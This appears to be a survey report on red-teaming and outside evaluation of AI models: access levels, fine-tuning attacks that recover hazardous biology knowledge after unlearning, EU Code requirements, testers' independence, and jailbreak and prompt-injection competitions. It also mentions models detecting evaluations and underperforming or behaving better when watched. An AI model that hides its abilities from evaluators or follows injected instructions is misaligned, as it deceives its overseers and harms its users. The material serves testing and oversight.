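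White-box access carries the greatest risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have the developer's product and could remove its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues propose several protections. In one, which they call "de facto white-box" access, testers send their programs to the developer's servers and get back only the results. Testers could write the programs on a mock model first. Alternatively, under contracts that punish leaks, testers could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they visit. Casper and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the risk to about the level that developers already accept from their own staff, who may leave for a competitor.

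Some results contain enough information to rebuild the weights, so keeping the weights on the server does not protect them by itself. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such a service both flexible and secure. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The evidence for what testers can find with white-box access therefore comes mostly from open-weight models.

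### Tampering with the model

Che and colleagues measured how much more testers find when they can change the model and not just its input. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight unlearning methods to try to remove biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm while leaving the model's other knowledge intact. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model that other researchers had published, making 65 models in all.

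Testers then used eleven attacks to try to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the input. The other six changed the model itself: two altered its internal values as it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to work for any question, so that success would show recovered knowledge rather than one forced answer. The testers scored each attack by the model's share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25 per cent.

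| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall score for removing the knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. A team that tried only the five input attacks would have seen the model score barely above guessing and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought back nearly all of it. The tamper attack resistance method withstood tampering much better, though it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluent text.

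The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points. That little training is unlikely to teach a model biology from scratch, so the unlearning methods had most probably left the knowledge in the model and only made it hard to reach.

Che and colleagues also tested whether developers can use tampering to anticipate input attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. As a stricter check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack that only its staff on the project knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

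These results support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of the worst behaviour that prompts could cause. Input attacks give only a lower bound, because testers may not find the worst behaviour. But the fine-tuning estimate can be far too high. For representation rerouting, input attacks reached 28 per cent and fine-tuning reached 66 per cent. Testers may have missed more effective prompts, or there may be no prompt that can recover what fine-tuning can. If the model's users can't fine-tune it, the lower figure could be closer to the real risk.

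Two of the five input attacks used gradients to construct their prompts, and a third used the model's own token probabilities, so the experiment did not compare black-box with white-box testing. A black-box team could not have run those three attacks directly on the target and would have had even less information than the input column suggests.

All 65 models came from the same small model, and larger ones may behave differently. A parallel test used attacks to try to make nine models with refusal training comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning was again generally stronger than prompts, but these models were also versions of Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026) covers a wider range, with 21 open-weight models and nine tampering attacks. It also measures whether a model is still useful after tampering, which matters because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works.

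### Is black-box testing enough?

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even if the public will only use the model as a black box. A finite number of queries can show that a model has a failure but cannot prove that it has none. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it. White-box auditors can do everything that black-box auditors can, and can also look for flaws in other ways when queries find none.

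*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests examine how the system behaves, work on models of any design, and expose less of the developer's proprietary information. This position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, since the minimum may not be enough. The disagreement is about when auditors need more access, which the paper leaves open.

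A stronger reply is that black-box tests match what most real attackers can do. NIST's taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on AI agents succeed with black-box access. Computer security researchers made the point earlier. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues' slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and explains that they could not identify anyone who had done so in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intrusions.

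That software differs from a chatbot in ways that weaken the comparison. Outsiders cannot normally query an intrusion detector, whereas anyone can send a chatbot thousands of messages. Attackers can also use gradients to develop prompts on an open-weight model, then try them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of their time, were developed this way. Shahriar and colleagues describe a similar attack on commercial assistants, including Mistral's Le Chat, that used prompts developed on open-weight models to extract personal data. A red team can use this method without white-box access to its target if it has a suitable open-weight model.

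Deeper access does not guarantee better results either. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an AI agent using various tools could identify a behaviour hidden in another model. The most successful tools used only black-box access. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group of models but made almost no difference in another.

This result conflicts less with Che and colleagues' than it seems to, because their strongest attacks changed the model's weights, while the white-box tools in *AuditBench* worked with activations. At least with current tools, there is therefore a stronger case for letting testers fine-tune a model than for letting them study its internals. Fine-tuning access is also easier to grant, since some developers already sell it through an API.

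Which level a developer needs depends on the question:

| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| A customer's account | What can people get out of the product as it stands? |
| Black-box, with a helpful-only version and classifiers off | What could the model do if the safeguards failed, and which safeguard is stopping it now? |
| Grey-box | How likely is a particular output, and does a suppressed ability come back after a little training? |
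| White-box | How does the model hold up against attacks stronger than any the developer expects, and what inside it causes a failure? |

The threat model may determine how much access testers need. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, every attacker will have white-box access from the day of release, and a black-box test will not cover what they can do. Developers have not always tested for attacks that use this access. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models, mention no tampering attacks before release.

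## What testers are told and how long they have

Two teams can have the same access to a model and still run very different tests. Suppose both can query a helpful-only version and switch the classifiers off. One team also receives the system prompt, a list of known weaknesses and four weeks, while the other gets only a login and three days. Both tests count as black-box, but the second team will spend much of its time working out things the developer could have told it.

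For this reason, Charnock and colleagues grade three aspects separately: what testers can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. Giving knowledge its own scale avoids confusion over whether "grey-box" means partial access or partial information. The drawbacks for the developer also differ, since information and model access can both expose secrets, while a longer test takes up staff time and may delay a release.

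### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues divide the information testers may receive into four kinds, each with three levels of disclosure. "Dual-use" material has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites left out; dual-use topics included | Share of dual-use material, by language; how much got past the filters | Full breakdown of the data; how staff selected it; supervised searches |
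| Deployment configuration | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Connections to data and other software; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Bare statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design of the filters; their thresholds and error rates | Direct use of the classifiers; the data used to train refusals |

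Facts about the training data can help testers decide where to look. If a developer discloses that its filters removed most of the dangerous biology content from English text but missed more of it in other languages, testers can try those languages first.

Knowing the deployment configuration helps testers build a realistic test. An agent depends on software called scaffolding, which assembles its prompts and handles failed steps. Better scaffolding can improve an agent's performance considerably without any change to the model. Testers who have to build their own scaffolding may end up with something worse than the real product's and underestimate what customers will be able to do.

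Testers who are given the developer's internal results can compare them with their own. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. That statement is reassuring, but it gives no detail about how OpenAI tested. A full report might show that a developer had measured dangerous abilities only with safeguards on, which would make the model look safer than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

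Testers who are given details of the safeguards can concentrate on weak points. If a classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary prose but only 80 per cent of those written as computer code, a team that knows this will start with code.

The categories of information and access overlap somewhat. This table lists direct use of the classifiers under information, but Charnock and colleagues also list it as a form of white-box access.

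The more a developer tells testers, the more information could leak. Transcripts of dangerous tests may contain hazardous material, and people who evaluate several developers' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. To reduce these risks, a developer can redact passages that do not affect the results, issue accounts that expire, or have testers read sensitive documents under supervision.

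Giving testers information may also narrow their search. A team that starts from the developer's list of known weaknesses could spend its time on variations of them and miss something the developer never considered. If the test is long enough, the organisers could hold the list back for the first few days.

### The government safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies told the testers how the safeguards were built and gave them records of known vulnerabilities and information about content policies, the rules on what a model may answer. The companies also supplied the classifier versions and scores already described.

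The records of known vulnerabilities help testers avoid rediscovering what the developer already knows. The content policy helps them decide what counts as a successful attack, and the design shows which safeguards an attack has to get past.

Suppose a harmful request must pass three filters, and a tester's attempts get past each filter one time in ten. If the filters fail independently, one attempt in a thousand passes all three. A tester who sees only the final outcome needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of one success. A tester who knows about the filters and can test each one alone needs about 30 attempts per filter for the same chance of getting past it, or about 90 in total. That tester would probably find a weakness in every filter, though the three tricks may still fail when combined in one message.

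Charnock and colleagues write that the extra material was meant to help testers identify weaknesses more accurately. They also cite both companies' accounts as examples of how outside results can help a developer improve its safeguards. But they don't compare these testers with a team that attacked the same safeguards without the material. The institutes also received deeper access, so it is unclear how much the access and the material each contributed.

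### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. They match each level to a standard in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The last row of the table is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation and has no official status.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
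|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box | Most grey-box methods, including fine-tuning | White-box |
| Training data | Topics included and left out; areas covered in fine-tuning | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents and how staff selected them |
| Deployment configuration | System prompt and tools | Also connections to other software and sampling settings | Also the design of the agent scaffolding |
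| Internal evaluations | Statements about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, filter design and performance figures | Same as AL1 | Also filter thresholds, safety training data and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates; new models with low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results |
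| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The labels can mislead. AL1 is labelled as providing "minimal" information, but it includes details of the safeguards that count as "substantial" on the paper's scale. The paper also describes AL1 testers as having too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, but elsewhere presents the same 20 business days as enough for both. A report that gives only "AL1" would leave readers unsure what the testers had, so it should list the individual entries as well. A developer may in any case choose a different level for each row.

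### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale, which the AI Act calls systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

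The Code's wording only partly supports the three access levels. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to give evaluation teams "adequate access" and lists what this may include "as appropriate": activations, gradients, raw token scores, the model's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues spread these items over all three levels, whereas the Code puts them in a single list.

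The three standards come from the Code's glossary, which defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available, and the state of the art goes beyond it. The glossary does not tie any of the three to a particular form of access. Best practice can change as developers change what they accept, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues expect to revise their levels.

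A stronger objection to treating AL1 as the minimum is that it does not include fine-tuning. In the Code's opening principles, Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For full evaluations, they require state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and they give fine-tuning as an example. AL1 may be enough for a model whose low risk simpler tests can establish, but the Code gives little support for using it as the general minimum.

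Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting "best practice" or "state of the art" may not be enough to comply. A developer that signs the Code must also be able to justify its choice of standard if asked by the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models.

Samwald and colleagues also say that evaluation teams must have enough staff, computing power and engineering support, partly so that they can spot software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The developer may accept an outside team's own assurance that it has enough staff.

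### Twenty business days and one week

Under the Code, testers must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, but the wording allows a shorter period when testers repeat a simple, established test and a longer one when the method is new.

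Actual tests have often been much shorter than the 20 business days in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before the Code. In public documents up to January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, but they caution that unpublished arrangements may differ.

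A developer that allows a one-week test has not necessarily broken the Code, because the 20 days are an example and some models are exempt from outside evaluation. A model is exempt if the developer can show that it is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable earlier one. Developers that searched early and could not find qualified evaluators are also exempt. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, so a developer that waits for the call to close before starting a 20-day test needs about eight weeks.

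A week leaves testers little time to recover from mistakes, because they have to do some things in order. Suppose a team takes three days to connect its software to a new model, runs its tests on the fourth, and discovers on the fifth that a bug made half the tasks impossible to complete. Its low scores are weak evidence about the model, and it has no time to repeat the work. With 20 days, it could fix the bug, run everything again and design a new test around anything surprising.

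Adding testers only partly makes up for a short testing period. Ten people working for one week put in 50 working days, compared with 40 for two people working for 20 business days. But the larger team still cannot correct a fault until a first run has exposed it.

Longer tests have drawbacks too. They take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change a lot in the last 20 business days before release, so the version testers examined may differ from the one customers receive.

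### Minimum conditions for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The forum recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. It also recommends fine-tuning access if users can fine-tune the model.

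This approach bases the level of access on what the evaluators want to establish, so the level varies between tests. A team measuring how often a chatbot insults its users may need only the finished product and its system prompt, while a team trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs much more access. An agreed standard also leaves less to negotiate before each test, which is useful when the whole engagement lasts a week.

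SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its staff test versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. The EU Code, in contrast, includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards. To learn both how the product behaves and what the model could do without its safeguards, a developer has to supply both versions and enough time to test them.

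### Can one aspect make up for another?

Charnock and colleagues argue that more of one aspect can partly make up for less of another but cannot replace it. They support this with examples and did not run an experiment.

Their best case for a trade-off is that token probabilities can save time. Suppose testers ask a model *n* questions to estimate its average success rate, and let *p* be its chance of answering a given question correctly. If they take one answer to each question, the variance of their estimate is

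[Var(*p*) + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)] / *n*.

Var(*p*) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) reflects luck in the individual answers. Testers who can read *p* directly from the token probabilities eliminate the luck. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(*p*) is 1/12 and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6. Removing the luck cuts the variance by two-thirds, so the testers need only a third as many questions for the same precision. This saves considerable work if experts have to write each question. Reading *p* from token probabilities helps much less with long written answers or with tasks that take an agent hours.

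The case for giving testers more information to make up for less time is weaker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer with a tight deadline could supply richer information to help testers interpret results faster. But they warn that extra information is worth less in a short test because testers won't have time to read it. Both can be true, depending on the document. A system prompt takes minutes to read and may save days of guessing, whereas a large archive of transcripts could take up the whole week.

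A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A black-box team is unlikely to type the trigger by chance, however long it works. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would remain very hard to detect with black-box access even if the team had the full training data. The data might contain the trigger, but the testers would have to recognise it. White-box access makes detection easier, but a team that gets it for three days may not finish setting up its tools.

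On this evidence, the claim is plausible for small shortfalls, but nobody can yet quantify how much extra access, information or time makes up for a lack of the others. Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same model with different combinations of the three and comparing what the teams find.

### Whether the defenders know

Secrecy can also apply to the people being tested. In an announced test, the staff who operate the safeguards know that testers are at work, while in an unannounced test only a few managers know. Security teams use unannounced tests to check whether these staff notice an attack and respond properly.

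Whether staff know about a test matters most when a safeguard depends on people. Suppose a developer's staff review suspicious accounts and ban those that misuse the model. In an announced test, they would probably exempt the testers' accounts so that the work could continue. The testers could then look for weaknesses in the model and its filters for weeks, but they would not learn how soon the staff would have stopped a real attacker. An unannounced test measures how long the staff take to ban the testers. However, the testers will make fewer attempts, and a manager who knows about the test must be ready to step in before the staff call the police or shut the product down.

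Automatic filters should work the same way in both kinds of test, provided that nobody changes their settings. A developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could change the settings for those accounts, or could study the testers' prompts and train the model to pass. The EU Code (Samwald et al.) addresses part of this problem by barring developers from undermining an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. An unannounced test of the staff who review accounts would need that permission, because their job is to review suspicious messages.

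The Code also includes red teaming of a developer's own network and buildings, and a security team to respond to malicious activity. It does not specify whether that team should know about the tests in advance.

Even if no employee knows about a test, the model may recognise it. Samwald and colleagues count it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A model could also behave better than usual in a test it recognises. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who know the deployment configuration can make their scenarios look more like ordinary use, but a week may be too short to build such scenarios.

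## Who carries out the testing

Most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, according to Microsoft's July 2026 post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. But developers also hire testing firms, invite experts in fields such as medicine, give government institutes early access, support university researchers and sponsor public competitions. Some run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw that fits the published rules.

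| Performer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who owns and may publish the findings | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Flaws that take inside knowledge, or that appear in early versions | Attacks that the builders did not think of |
| Hired firm | Developer | Developer, in the contract | Usually the developer, or the firm with the developer's approval | Technical weaknesses in whatever the contract covers | Flaws that the client would rather not hear about |
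| Invited experts | Developer, in fees or free use of models | Developer at first; experts may widen it | Ownership varies; developer approves publication | Errors that only a specialist or a native speaker would recognise | Attacks that take hacking skill |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute and developer, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Weak safeguards and national security risks | Everyday harms outside its remit |
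| Academic partner | Universities, grants and gifts | Researchers | Researchers, unless a contract limits them | Problems that take long study | Flaws in versions that only the developer has |
| Public competition | Sponsors, in prizes | Organisers and sponsors | Organisers, who may keep working attacks private | A large variety of tricks in a short time | Failures that earn no prize |
| Bug bounty | Developer, per accepted report | Developer, in the rules | Depends on the rules; often only after a repair | Repeatable flaws in finished products | Rare failures, and any outside the rules |

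These are typical arrangements, but a contract can change any of them. The last two columns are partly inference, because the evidence comes from separate cases rather than from one model that all seven kinds of tester attacked.

### In-house teams

An in-house team can start testing a model before the developer is ready to show it to anyone else. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest using internal testers early on to work out where outsiders should concentrate. They also suggest using internal testers when trade secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical.

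Familiarity with a system can narrow what testers look for. A practitioner whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs related to the training and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination and skip attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed them. Such testing would not reveal any documented attack that the engineers had missed.

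Red teams in the study were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team (the defenders). Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At a social media company, each tester on a team of four watched for an assigned list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond the lists. Such a team could miss cruel comments that contained none of the keywords.

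### Hired firms under pressure

A hired firm may have skills that the developer lacks, but it also wants the client's next contract. Ren and colleagues spoke to two testers from outsourcing firms, and both described pressure to go easy. One had tested weather prediction software, where his team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI and generated fake disaster reports. Managers later became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, although the defenders could not repair the flaw. The second tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

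Two people's recollections don't show how common such pressure is. Ren and colleagues also blame timing more than fees. Most of the testing they heard about began after developers had built the software, when a serious flaw could delay the release. In-house testers felt the same pressure. One, who tested a virtual try-on app, mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Still, working for a separate company did not protect the two outsourced testers, and a firm that depends on repeat business has an extra reason to give in to that pressure.

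### Independence, expertise and knowledge of the system

The labels "internal" and "external" hide differences in testers' independence, expertise and knowledge of the particular system. A tester can have any one of these without the others, so it is more useful to assess each separately. Independence depends on what the tester would lose by reporting a bad result, and expertise is the ability to cause a failure and recognise it.

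The two outsourced testers had expertise but limited independence. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years as a researcher, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. Leaving made her more independent because she no longer relied on OpenAI for a salary, but she still knew how such a company works.

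Experts in a subject may not understand the AI system they are testing. One company in Ren and colleagues' study invited psychologists to help train and test a therapy chatbot. The psychologists knew therapy but were unfamiliar with how generative AI works. Their standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them.

A narrow test scope can waste a tester's expertise. A government project invited a specialist in risk and crisis management to test its chatbot, then gave him a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them, which someone without his training could have done.

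An outside evaluator's independence depends on how it gets access to models as well as on who pays it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). These terms remove the most obvious reason to favour the developer, but even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release, and so may hesitate to embarrass it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, along with possible conflicts of interest.

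Critics also question the independence of some evaluators because of their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such ties could give an evaluator a stake in finding danger even if it faces no commercial pressure.

How independent testers need to be depends on the purpose of the test. If a developer wants a list of flaws to repair, it can check each reported attack by running it again, so it matters little who found the attack. If the developer wants to convince the public that a model is safe, the main evidence is that testers tried hard and found nothing. The public can't verify how hard they tried, so it has to trust the testers.

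### How OpenAI chooses outside experts

OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its models since 2022, when it released the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues describe how it selects them. Staff first list their open questions about the model and the threats that worry them, then look for people with relevant knowledge. For the language model GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Depending on the model, staff may also vary the testers' profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. The testers can be individuals, academic groups or specialist companies.

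OpenAI's staff set the first testing priorities because they have already seen early results. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that outside testers then refine or widen those priorities. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions, whereas a more structured test may specify the subject, threat model and report format.

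OpenAI's filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* counts more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and worked with successive versions of the model over several months. Ahmad and colleagues report that the testing exposed a fault in which the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice during a spoken conversation. OpenAI used the findings to build safeguards and an automatic check for the fault. It also used the recordings to test how well the model performed for different speakers, since they contained a wider range of voices and accents than a small office team could have supplied.

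Outside testers of DALL-E 2 found they could get around its ban on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. This example comes from OpenAI itself, and Ahmad and colleagues do not compare the outside testers with an in-house team with the same time and budget.

OpenAI's later accounts give more space to specialist organisations. In a mid-2025 response to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it named the testers it had worked with, including the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In November 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment:

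- In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to investigate a risk such as cyberattacks or deception.
- In a methodology review, outsiders check how OpenAI did its own tests. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outside organisations could have run the large fine-tuning experiments themselves. The reviewers' advice led to changes, and OpenAI gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.
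- In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Biology experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, which it defines in this post as stress-testing particular safeguards. A count of OpenAI's "red teamers" could therefore leave out the biologists, even though they looked for dangerous abilities before release.

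OpenAI was still revising its approach in 2026. In May it published recommendations for outside tests in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. In November it announced a pilot for embedded evaluators. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

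### What outside testers may publish

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports after such a review. Readers have no way of knowing whether OpenAI asked for changes or refused to approve other reports.

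OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One allows testers to use their work for non-commercial research and teaching, but requires written approval before they publish anything. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement. Under another excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected. It also exempts non-commercial research based on a version that OpenAI has released to the public.

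Suppose a tester under the second set of terms finds in June that an unreleased model helps with a cyberattack, and OpenAI releases the model in July. The tester can then repeat the attack on the public version and publish the result without approval. But if the attack worked only on a helpful-only version, or if OpenAI repaired the flaw before release, the tester could not repeat it on the public version. The public would then learn what the earlier version could do only if OpenAI gave permission.

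### Government institutes and universities

Government institutes don't depend on developers for revenue, and their staff may have access to intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers that no company can see. But the institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models, at least where testing is voluntary. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that in 2026 Microsoft joined other developers in making agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The US agreement covers unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse, and shared methods and datasets for testing.

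A government institute can also leave the testing to a company. In early 2025 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose the firm Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. The two would develop tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. This arrangement would save the government the expense of building its own testing facilities. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, each developer could choose whether to share its results with the institute. Developers could therefore withhold bad results, so the results the institute received might look better than the full set.

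University researchers usually have more freedom to choose their questions. Ren and colleagues interviewed some who reported their findings directly to regulators, whereas the companies in the study mostly tried to avoid regulators' attention.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, supports research at 18 university labs on six continents through gifts. It also includes a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's own red team to test subjects, languages and regions that its staff don't know well enough. Microsoft argues that outside expertise is often essential because no single internal team can cover every language and field.

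The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not tie the money to product requirements or particular results. NYU (2026) and the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) each reported a gift of $25,000. If the other labs received the same, the total was $450,000. Each gift would cover only part of one researcher's annual cost, so no lab is likely to depend on it. The gifts are better understood as research support than as engagements, because they do not pay for any particular test and, as announced, come with no special access to Microsoft's models. The specialist network is closer to red teaming as defined here, though Microsoft did not publish the network's terms on pay, ownership or publication.

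### Public competitions

Public competitions have grown since the DEF CON event of 2023. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that ran online from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it, and the sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, some unreleased, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 years old, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence which ones people attacked.

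An AI judge marked each submission within moments, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes. Prizes totaling $171,800 rewarded speed, the first success against a target, and the total number of successes, so that entrants would try different strategies. New scenarios appeared every week.

The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests. Both rates are higher than the overall 3.4 per cent because the organisers calculated them per user session, and a session can contain many attempts.

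Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. Zou and colleagues warn that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be too high because o3 was added after participants had practiced on the other models for weeks. Comparisons are therefore fairer when all models are added on the same day.

Gray Swan ran a later three-week competition with a harder goal and $40,000 in prizes, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all of the 41 scenarios, keep its final message from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

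| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the later contest, success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these figures and the 27.1 per cent of 2025 doesn't show that agents had become much safer, because the later figures are per attempt and most attacks also had to stay hidden. Entrants in the later contest could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the successes make up 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions.

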